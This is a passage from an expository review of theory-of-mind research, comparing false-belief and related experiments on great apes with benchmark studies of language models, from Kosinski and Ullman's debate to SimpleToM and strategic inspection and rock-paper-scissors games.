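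Of the 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, 30 looked at either haystack as the man approached, and 20 of those looked first at the one where he wrongly believed King Kong was. Chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in ten. In a second film, about a stolen stone in a box, 17 out of 22 looked first where the man wrongly believed the stone was, which would happen by chance about one time in sixty. For the 29 apes that watched both films, the combined result was much stronger (p = 0.001). The apes are unlikely to have learned a rule specific to men attacking haystacks, but Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that a general rule about where people search could still explain the looking.

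Three years later, some of the same researchers added a goggles test in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate* (Kano and colleagues, 2019). Apes first handled a barrier that was opaque for some of them and see-through for others, though both versions looked the same from a distance. They then watched a man go behind the barrier while somebody moved an object and took it away. Only the apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque expected him to search in the old place. Both groups saw the man do the same things, so a rule about his behaviour can't explain the difference.

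This is close to the kind of evidence that Povinelli and Vonk had said would convince them, but Povinelli wasn't convinced. Henley and Povinelli criticized the experiment in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;* (2020), and in his longer essay that year Povinelli wrote that his earlier optimism about such experiments needed "considerable dampening". People may change their minds about what a test shows, but anyone who does so after the result should explain what they had overlooked.

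The looking method has a more serious problem. The ape study copied the design of a 2007 study of two-year-olds that other researchers have struggled to repeat. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts, with 48 children and then with 78. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) tested 160 toddlers, using the original films and with two of the original authors taking part. Only about half of the children looked where the person was about to go, even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs, so the method could not show whether they understood false beliefs.

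These failures are a good reason to give the results with apes less weight until independent teams replicate them. They don't refute those results, because the apes may have found their film more engaging than the toddlers found theirs. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) adds some support, reporting that apes also passed a false-belief test that doesn't depend on eye movements.

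### Studies from 2025 and 2026

SciTechDaily's *Mind-Reading Bonobos Show They Know What You Miss* (2025) describes an experiment in which three bonobos watched someone put a treat under one of three cups. Luke Townrow, a researcher, sat opposite and asked where the treat was, and the bonobo got the treat if he found it. The bonobo usually sat and waited if Townrow had seen the treat go under the cup, but quickly pointed to the right cup if he hadn't.

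Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objected that the bonobos had learned during practice that a person who watched the food being hidden would hand it over without any pointing. The bonobos may just have learned when pointing was unnecessary. The test wasn't new enough to meet Dennett's 1978 requirement that tests of this kind be new to the animal.

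Understanding a false belief requires keeping in mind a situation that one knows isn't real. One of the three bonobos, Kanzi, could apparently do this. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* (2026) describes how an experimenter pretended to pour juice into two empty cups and then to pour one back. When asked where the juice was, Kanzi pointed to the correct cup 68% of the time, without any reward. But Kanzi was a single bonobo who understood English and had spent his life among researchers. In National Geographic's *Can bonobos use their imagination?*, the psychologist Natalie Awad Schwob asks for data from apes with a more typical upbringing.

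People readily see triangles moving around a screen as chasing or fleeing from each other. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (2026) suggests that chimpanzees see agency only in figures that look like animals, so a test that uses shapes could miss an ability they have.

### What changed experts' minds

In 1991, Povinelli believed that chimpanzees reason about mental states, but his begging experiments changed his mind. For a while, other leading researchers interpreted their results much as he did. In 1998, Heyes concluded that twenty years of work on primates had brought no substantial progress. Call and Tomasello (2008) found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perception and knowledge, but none that they understand false beliefs.

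Different kinds of experiment supported that conclusion. They showed, for example, that chimpanzees distinguish a person who won't give them food from one who can't, and an accident from a deliberate act. The conclusion was also credible because Call and Tomasello took the failures into account and claimed only what the successes supported. The eye-tracking results of 2016 reopened the question of whether chimpanzees understand false beliefs. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?* (2025) cites the food competition experiment as showing that chimpanzees take account of what others see.

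The begging experiments had less influence than they deserved. Another laboratory confirmed important parts of the results, but many researchers set them aside on the theory that chimpanzees use their understanding of other minds only when competing. According to Povinelli, the team that had promoted this theory later found that it didn't matter whether the chimpanzees were competing or cooperating. If so, nobody has properly explained why chimpanzees beg from people in blindfolds.

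More controls did not satisfy the remaining sceptics, partly because, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out, the two sides don't agree on what it takes for an animal to represent a mental state. No experiment can settle that disagreement, but it may not need to be settled for purposes such as predicting which banana a chimpanzee will take.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Researchers gave apes an unfamiliar false-belief problem by showing them a person dressed as King Kong. It is much harder to find a new test for a language model, because its training data may include the published tests and discussions of them. The goggles test doesn't transfer easily either. It relies on the subject using its own experience of a blocked view to predict what someone else will do. A language model has no such experience, but it could make the same prediction from the many descriptions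 in its training data of what people do when they can't see.

Apes are also our relatives, which gives some reason to expect that similar behaviour has similar causes. Povinelli and Vonk think this reason is weak, since some bats use echoes to find their way and their closest relatives don't. The reason doesn't apply to language models, which aren't related to us.

In other respects a model is much easier to study. Povinelli had seven chimpanzees and Townrow had three bonobos, and every trial taught the animals something about the next one. Researchers can give a model thousands of different problems, each to an identical copy with no memory of the others. They can also ask it to explain why the man is walking to the wrong haystack, then change the story and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

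## False-belief tests given to language models

The debate about language models and false beliefs has gone much like the one about chimpanzees. Researchers report a success, a critic changes the test story so that a cruder method would give the wrong answer, and the next study has better controls. The debate about language models has moved faster because a model can take a new test the same day.

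### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) used forty false-belief tasks. A research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote new stories for them, to reduce the risk that the stories had appeared in the models' training data. In one story from the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label but doesn't look inside.

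Psychologists call this an unexpected contents task and have given versions of it to children since 1987, for instance with a crayon box full of sweets. A child who passes says that Sam will expect chocolate, although the child knows that Sam would be wrong.

In Kosinski's test, a language model reads a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside it. The model then completes one of two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and can clearly see that it is full of ___, which tests whether the model has followed the story. In the second, she phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ___, which tests what the model expects her to believe. GPT-4 completed the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" in all 1,000 attempts at each. When Kosinski swapped the two words throughout the story, GPT-4 swapped its answers.

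Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. With no story, it usually predicted that Sam had found a bag of money. After the sentence about popcorn, it predicted that she would say popcorn, correctly, since nothing had misled her yet. Its prediction moved towards chocolate once the false label appeared, and became certain only after the sentence in which she doesn't look inside. A model that only recognised the whole story as a familiar type would be unlikely to change its answer at just these points.

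### Ullman's alterations

The first version of the paper based a bold claim on older models. A 2020 version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of the tasks, roughly the same as children aged three and a half. A January 2022 version solved 70%, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90%.

Kosinski's paper first appeared in February 2023. The same month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of its stories in ways that shouldn't trouble anyone who understands beliefs. One was the popcorn story, and the other was an unexpected transfer task in which John puts the cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and John comes home. GPT-3.5 had correctly said that John would think the cat was in the basket in the original version.

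| Change to the story | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's answer (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | She has no reason to think chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
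| The cat's containers are transparent | New place | Old place (94%) |
| The cat is on top of the containers and John looks around | New place | Old place (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | New place | Old place (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New place | Old place (99%) |

When Ullman changed the story, GPT-3.5 mostly kept giving the answer to the original. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred questions like 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should call it 99% successful at multiplication, because it has probably memorised the easy answers. This is a good argument when the failures are systematic and the questions are fair. But many people who can multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads, so we need to know why the machine got it wrong.

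Some of Ullman's items leave room for doubt about this. The cat stories still include the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, even in the version where Mark has phoned to tell him. GPT-3.5 also gave inconsistent answers about Sam. It said that she believed the transparent bag was full of chocolate, but when the prompt said she was delighted with her find and asked what she loved eating, its most likely answer was popcorn (58%). An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported chocolate for this question too, a result Ullman traced to an accidental double space in the prompt. If a stray space can change the model's answer, its understanding of Sam is not very firm, and any single item is weak evidence.

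### Stories in which nobody is mistaken

In the revised paper, Kosinski made the tasks much harder to pass by a shortcut. Each false-belief story now came with three close variants in which the character is right: Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin phones to tell Sam the bag contains popcorn and he believes her. A model that assumed the character was wrong would pass the original story but fail the variants. Swapping the key words turned these four stories into eight, each with two sentences to complete, and a model had to complete all sixteen correctly to solve the task. Guessing between two words each time would succeed about once in 65,000 attempts.

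GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% after Kosinski reworded the stories on reviewers' advice, and to 20% when he added the new variants. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. An analysis of 178 studies of children found that six-year-olds scored about as well as GPT-4, though the children, unlike the models, did not need sixteen right answers to pass. Ullman was therefore right about GPT-3.5, whose original score was mostly not evidence that it followed what characters believed, but GPT-4 had passed a considerably more demanding test.

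GPT-4 did better on unexpected contents tasks (90%) than on unexpected transfer tasks (60%). Across the eleven models Kosinski tested, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at .98, which he took as a sign that a single ability was behind both. That inference is weak because the models ranged from GPT-1, released in 2018, to GPT-4, and almost any two language skills would have improved together over that range.

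Kosinski also complained that Ullman had altered only two of the forty stories, and that a few failures don't show that a model lacks theory of mind or how often it fails. The journal version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), makes a more modest claim than the earlier version. It says that a "ToM-like ability" may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

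The same difference between standard and altered stories appears in tests of beliefs about beliefs. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which large models such as GPT-4 passed the well-known version of such a test but did not always pass reworded versions.

### Why the transparent bag was so hard

None of Kosinski's variants used a transparent container. When other researchers made the containers transparent in the unexpected contents stories, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time. That is worse than guessing between two words, so the models must have been following the label.

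Kosinski suggested that a model might fail such an item because it doesn't understand transparency, much as poor children once failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this and other explanations in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In fourteen stories, they supplied one missing inference at a time to see which inferences GPT-4 needed.

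GPT-4 was right 20% of the time when the story said only that the container was "transparent". Adding that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container raised the score to 40%, and adding that she looks at it "and recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%. To check whether the extra sentence helped only by putting more words between the label and the answer, the team tried one in which she recognises what the label says, and GPT-4 scored 27%. It scored 56% with a sentence in which she "visualizes" the contents, so mentioning her mind wasn't enough to reach 90% either.

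GPT-4 could evidently use the fact that a character knew something when told it, but it often failed to infer that a woman looking at popcorn knows that it is popcorn. Using a stated fact in this way is better than matching the story to a memorised one, but the failure is a serious gap because in ordinary life we mostly have to work out what people know from what is in front of them.

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories in Ullman's style to 757 people. GPT models did badly, as expected, but people unexpectedly failed on half of the alterations too. According to Pi and colleagues, the transparent container was one of the alterations people struggled with.

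Because people also fail such items, a model's failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks understanding. Suppose that half of the people who plainly understand beliefs get an item wrong, and that every system without understanding does too. A failure then only doubles the odds that the system lacks understanding. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had followed a familiar script or had overlooked the physics of transparency. The human participants were paid to answer an online survey, and some may have skimmed. Hardly any of them would go by the label if they were standing in front of a clear bag of popcorn. But if people's errors can be explained by careless reading rather than ignorance, the same explanation should be considered for a model's errors.

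### A wrong answer caused by caution

Strachan and colleagues ran the altered stories as a side experiment to their main study, which compared models with people on several kinds of test. About fifty people took each test, and each model was tested in fifteen separate sessions. The researchers wrote new items for the published tests in case the models had seen the originals in training. People and models were nearly perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining why characters in short stories lied, joked or bluffed. GPT-3.5 was about level with people on hints and the short stories but worse on irony, and LLaMA2-70B was worse than people on all three.

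The order was reversed on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible, and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The main question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people and GPT-3.5 scored close to zero, while LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people and both GPT models.

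The GPT models correctly answered that Jill would be hurt. But when asked what Lisa knew, they nearly always replied that the story didn't give enough information. They answered that the speaker did know in only two of 349 responses. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew, able to generate the right explanation but not rank it above the others, or able to identify the most likely explanation but unwilling to commit to it. So the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right, which supports the third explanation.

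A model that always assumed ignorance would also get every item right, because the speaker in a faux pas story never knows the fact that makes her remark offensive. A follow-up test therefore used new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that she didn't, or suggested neither. GPT-4 changed its answers in the same direction as people did. In the neutral version, it said that it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2-70B gave much the same answers whether the remark was neutral or implied knowledge, and it said in every case that somebody had spoken out of turn. It had seemed to do better on the original test because it was biased toward assuming ignorance.

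"Not enough information" is a defensible answer about Lisa, because she might have known and been rude. Strachan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training against unsupported statements made the GPT models reluctant to say more than that. Under the standard scoring, this caution counted as a failure to understand her, while the model that hadn't distinguished one speaker from another got full marks.

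### The same problem with fruit and with films

A model could pass many tests through a collection of separate habits, without one general theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026), a Yale study, looked for such a theory. The model could be wrong about people, as long as it was wrong in the same way everywhere. The theory should be coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it works the same way when the subject changes) and consistent (its explanations fit its predictions).

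In the first setting, ContainerWorld, a man called Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket is about fifty steps away in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Nine combinations of contents, nine of beliefs and three tastes make 243 questions.

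To test coherence, the researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of a simple program that weighs Jason's beliefs, tastes and effort, and with versions that leave some of these out. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program best. The test was fairly easy, since Jason should cross the room only if he expects nothing he likes in the box and something he likes in the basket. That happens in 36 of the 243 cases, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. But GPT-4o's answers matched the full program better than that policy, so it must sometimes have predicted that he would cross the room when his beliefs and tastes gave him reason to.

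To test abstractness, the researchers translated the problem into a second setting, MovieWorld, where the character is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the language. A film starting in 5 minutes corresponds to the box beside him, and one starting in 90 minutes corresponds to the distant basket. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Every question about fruit has a counterpart about films, so a model with one general theory should give matching answers. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to reason backwards, from what the character did to what he believed or wanted.

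| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What he will do | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| What he believes | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| What he wants | .18 | .09 to .27 |
| Both what he believes and what he wants | .39 | .20 to .57 |

A correlation of .48 means the answers about fruit account for less than a quarter of the variation in the answers about films. Inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well, but inferences about desires hardly did.

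The consistency test checked whether GPT-4o's explanations matched its predictions within each world. For example, if GPT-4o says that Jason walked to the basket because he dislikes apples, it should also predict that he will walk there when told that he dislikes apples. The researchers scored this strictly, by calculating what GPT-4o's predictions implied about Jason's beliefs and tastes, and generously, by accepting any explanation that led back to the right action. GPT-4o fell short on both measures. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and explanations are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than an imperfect score on the generous measure justifies.

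The design is excellent because a memorised false-belief story doesn't help the model. But the two worlds are less alike than they seem. Jason can take an apple from a box of apples and oranges and leave the oranges, but if a film is both action and romance, he has to sit through the romance. Someone who hates romance might sensibly wait 90 minutes for a pure action film, so some of the mismatch could reflect sensible reasoning about films. Giving people both sets of questions would show how much, but the study didn't compare human answers across the two worlds.

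It also tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, the result was 15 months old and developers had introduced a different kind of model.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. A month before the Yale study, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of them, including GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, and Claude with reasoning switched on and off. Because Ullman's stories might have been in the training data by then, the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles.

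All the models failed on one story and nearly all failed on another. On the remaining ten questions, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes", and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, pointing out that Jake had just put the toys there. This looks more like a lapse than a lack of knowledge. Reasoning gives a model the chance to catch such lapses, but someone who relies on the first answer is still misled.

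DeepSeek R1 had trouble with a different sentence. Jake's friend has told him that the box contains toys, and R1 had to judge whether it is true that Jake, who loves shoes, is delighted to find the box. R1 worked out that Jake knew about the toys and had no reason to be delighted, but then noticed that the text described him as delighted and answered "true". It made this error because it misunderstood the badly worded question, not because it misunderstood Jake.

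Every model failed a story in which Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back into the room. The models answered that Adu would look on the chest, and Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning, although Adu could see the flower as soon as he walked in. de Haan and colleagues think that a reader has to picture the scene to notice this, which is harder for a language model. The wording may also have contributed to the error. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room, but the new version omits this and ends with the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. Quite a few people might also answer that Adu would look on the chest first, but the study didn't ask any.

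The same paper reproduces more worrying results from other researchers, who tested OpenAI's o3-mini on reworded Sally–Anne stories. With little reasoning, the model correctly answered 62.5% of the false-belief questions and 65.5% of those where the character was not mistaken. With a lot of reasoning, it got 99.5% and 28.5% right. Longer reasoning hardly changed its average and mainly made it more likely to assume that somebody was mistaken. If this assumption caused all its wrong answers about characters who weren't mistaken, then with a lot of reasoning it said the character was mistaken in 99.5% of the cases where this was true and 71.5% of those where it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Another OpenAI model, o1, got better at the stories without a mistake when it reasoned for longer, so the problem doesn't affect every reasoning model equally.

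De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. The evidence for Claude fits this conclusion better than the evidence for o3-mini does.

Later studies have found fewer failures on easy items and more interesting failures on hard ones. *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark from March whose discussion covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, reports nearly perfect scores on simple tasks but a clear drop when models have to explain why something happened. In one task, a boy has changed his mind about what he wants, and models often failed only the last question, about why a character was surprised or confused. This weakness matters more than a missed detail about a bag because explaining people is the most important ability here.

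Models may make some errors on long stories because they lose track of events, rather than because they reason poorly about beliefs. A model that loses track of which drawer the keys are in can't identify who is wrong about where they are. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) proposes giving models a verified record of what happened at each step. If the errors then disappear, the test was mostly measuring how well models follow a plot. Any errors that remain are stronger evidence of trouble reasoning about beliefs.

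As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described leading models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests but brittle when the tests are changed in simple ways. No results on altered false-belief stories seem to be public yet for the models released that autumn. Those models may well answer correctly about Adu's flower. But Hu and colleagues warn that developers can "train away" a failure by adding new test items to the training data, which makes a model look more sophisticated without changing its method. Ullman foresaw this and apologised in a footnote to future researchers for publishing the altered stories.

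### Whether a test for children suits a machine

Kosinski argued that either language models that pass false-belief tests have theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it and psychologists, who have relied on them for decades, need to re-examine them.

Ullman rejects the choice. We judge minds partly by what we know about how their behaviour came about. We can ignore a recorded voice that tells us to have a nice day, though it would be rude to ignore a person who said it. A four-year-old has encountered far less language than a model has, and we have good reason to think the child's mind is built like ours. The same right answer can therefore be good evidence of understanding in the child but weak evidence of it in the model.

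The task may also be easier for a model. A child knows where the cat really is and has to ignore that knowledge to say where John will look. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a system with no body and no point of view of its own doesn't face this conflict. That may be only partly true, since *CoMMET* found that models sometimes fail to distinguish reality from belief. Children and models also need different controls. Muchovej and colleagues point out that developmental psychologists designed theirs to rule out simple observable cues, and didn't need to account for toddlers being familiar with the published research.

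Kosinski fairly replies to part of this by pointing out that children also seem to learn about minds from stories and conversations about people who disagree, so learning from such material can't by itself disqualify a model. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), a letter about the published study, Pang, Pang and colleagues ask researchers to build a case, as those who study animals have done, from different kinds of experiment that each exclude other explanations, including learned associations.

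Another reason to use different kinds of experiment is similar to Mancoridis and colleagues' point about exams. Children's abilities tend to develop together, so a child's answers about a short story involving a cat can indicate many other abilities. A language model can have one ability without another, as when LLaMA2-70B got nearly perfect marks for faux pas without distinguishing the speakers.

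## From naming a belief to acting on it: stories and strategic games

A language model can correctly answer that a woman doesn't know about a danger and then predict that she will run away from it. This is the knowing-doing gap again, and psychologists call its two sides explicit and applied theory of mind. *EnactToM* (2026) points out that most of the well-known text benchmarks test only whether models can report beliefs. Newer tests also test whether they can use beliefs in stories, games and planning tasks.

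### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier.

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No, because she can't see into the can.)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (She will pay.)
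- She pays. Was that reasonable? (Yes, because she had no way of knowing.)

The story doesn't describe what Mary sees or thinks, so a model has to use facts about crisp cans to infer what she doesn't know. Other stories involve faulty second-hand goods, locked phones and cheating that nobody witnessed. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human checkers approved.

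| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on every question, so guessing can't explain the lowest scores in the last column. Llama-3.1-405B called sensible behaviour unreasonable nine times out of ten, apparently because it judged people by what the reader knows. GPT-4o made the same mistake about a neighbour who sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even after the researchers told it to think step by step, it predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because the snake was dangerous.

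The high scores in the first column are weaker evidence than they look. As in the original faux pas test, nobody in these stories knows the hidden fact, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, scored 91.8% on what people know and 22.1% on what they will do, which looks more like a tendency to answer "no" than an understanding of what Mary knows.

On a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy fell much less than the models' did from the first question to the other two.

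GPT-5, from August 2025, seems to be the newest model with published scores for each question. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested some later models on 891 SimpleToM questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 67.0% right and GPT-5.6-Luna 49.7%, but these totals don't show which kind of question the models got wrong most often. They also aren't comparable with the earlier scores, since the same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24.4% in the original study and 55.2% in this one. Neither study tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since GPT-5.

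Chung and colleagues focused on Jev, a model that chooses from a list of answers and gives each a probability. Jev was at least 90% confident in nearly half of its SimpleToM answers, and 34.9% of those were wrong. On another theory-of-mind benchmark, it was that confident about as often, but only 1.8% of those answers were wrong. A model's confidence on one kind of social question is therefore a poor guide to its reliability on another.

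### Does a hint reveal a hidden ability?

The gap can be even wider in small models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised what people knew in 99.4% of SimpleToM stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Combining the reminder with a little extra training on an answered question from a similar story raised it to 69.7%.

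The three models in this study had between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results may not hold for frontier models. The exact figures also depend on the set-up. Gu and colleagues had tested nearly the same Llama model and got 88.1% for recognition and 38.5% for behaviour.

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning needed to predict Mary's behaviour from her ignorance, or it may have that reasoning and fail to use it. The improvement after a reminder seems to favour the second explanation. But the researchers conclude only that ordinary testing understates what the model can achieve, since the reminder may have supplied something the model lacked.

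I think the answer depends on how much of the task the hint completes. To predict what Mary will do, a model has to recognise that her knowledge matters and then work out what follows from it. In Gu and colleagues' version, the hint repeats the question about Mary's awareness along with the model's own answer, which supplies the first step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently do the second, because its score for predicting behaviour rose from 67.0% to 96.9% with the hint. But recognising when someone's knowledge matters is a large part of understanding people. A friend who remembers that you haven't heard bad news only when somebody asks whether you know will sooner or later say something hurtful.

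A hint that suits every story would be more useful, because a developer could build it into the system. Telling GPT-4o to consider everyone's mental state didn't help, and its behaviour score went from 49.5% to 47.3%. Telling it to reason step by step and think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of raised the score to 87.4%. A system with that instruction built in would do fairly well on stories like these, but the developer has to know in advance that awareness is what matters. The instruction might not help with a story about a man who knows all the facts but is too proud to act on them.

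The reminder may also work by a shortcut. The right prediction is always what an ignorant person would do, so anything that pushes a model towards that option raises its score. Researchers could check this by adding stories in which another shopper has told Mary about the mould. The reminder would then be that she knows about it, and a model that used this information would predict that she reports the mould.

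In Saxena and colleagues' own results, showing Llama an answered example raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. This gives some reason for suspicion, because a model that had learned to take Mary's ignorance into account should have improved on both.

Hints also failed on DynToM, a harder benchmark where people's mental states change over several scenes and each question has seven or eight possible answers. Even when given a table of the correct mental states, Llama got 22.0% right and the best of the three models got 42.2%. Having the correct mental states wasn't enough, but this doesn't prove the models lacked the ability, since a different hint might have worked.

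### The employee and the inspector

In a game, the player has to act without being asked what the opponent believes. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people in two games.

In each round of the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 points for working when inspected or for shirking when not inspected, and nothing otherwise. The employer is a computer program that learns from the employee's choices and accounts for how its own choices affect what the employee expects. People played 150 rounds and believed the employer was a real person. Models played for cents instead of points.

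| Player | Share of the maximum payoff | Share when told to predict the employer's move first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 44.8% |

Tossing a coin would earn 50% on average, so even people did only slightly better than chance. DeepSeek did much worse because it chose to work in only 1.4% of rounds, and the program learned to inspect it. Telling the weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing helped all of them. As with Mary, they did better when led to consider the other party.

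### Inferring a strategy from choices

Two players with similar scores may be thinking quite differently. To find out how they were thinking, Sohail and colleagues compared three theories of how a player learns:

- Reinforcement learning: the player repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the employer.
- Fictitious play: the player estimates how often the employer inspects and responds to that.
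- Influence play: the player also considers how their own choices change what the employer expects.

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance of an inspection, works, and gets inspected. With a learning rate of 0.2, a fictitious player moves a fifth of the way towards what happened, so the estimated chance of *no* inspection next time falls from 50% to 40%, and the best choice is to work again. An influence player makes the same adjustment but also reasons that the employer, who had put the chance of work at only 20%, will now expect more work and inspect less. At the same learning rate, this adds a fifth of the 80-point gap between the employer's estimate and what happened, or 16 points. That raises the estimated chance of no inspection to 56%, so the best choice is to shirk.

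Many such differences appear over 150 rounds. The researchers adjusted each theory's learning rates to fit the choices, then compared how well the theories predicted choices left out of the fitting. Influence play fitted both people and GPT-5 best. GPT-4.1 looked like a reinforcement learner at first, but looked like an influence player after the researchers told it to predict the employer's move.

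The theory that fits best may still be wrong, so the researchers also used each best-fitting theory to simulate a player and compared its behaviour with the real player's. The simulated people behaved much like real ones. The simulated GPT-5 worked about as often as the real one and earned about as much, but it changed its choice in 42.6% of rounds, compared with 53.1% for the real one. Influence play is the best of the theories they tried for GPT-5, but it leaves out part of what the model was doing. The method also assumes that players want to earn as much as they can. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and this one is reasonable for a game.

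### Opponents of known depth

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs, each of which reasoned to a fixed depth. The level-0 program tends to repeat its own most frequent moves, so if it favours rock, the player should play paper. The level-1 program predicts that the player will repeat their own most frequent move and plays to beat it. If the player has favoured paper, it plays scissors, so the player should switch to rock. The level-2 program predicts that the player will exploit its habits and plays to beat that response. In each case the player has to reason exactly one level deeper than the program. For the models, the researchers replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour some of the usual words.

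GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. With each increase in the opponent's level of sophistication, people's average score fell by about 0.03 points per round and DeepSeek's by 0.23, while GPT-5's rose by about 0.06. According to a fitted model that estimates, round by round, how deeply a player thinks the opponent is reasoning, GPT-5 mostly judged the depth correctly against every program, while people clearly did so only against the simplest.

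This is a big improvement on LLAMA-2 70B's play, but the comparison with people is not quite fair. GPT-5 had the last ten rounds in writing and no time limit, whereas people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. The estimates of depth exclude the 45% of rounds in which no single level was the clear favourite. Players who chose the right depth more often also did not score significantly higher.

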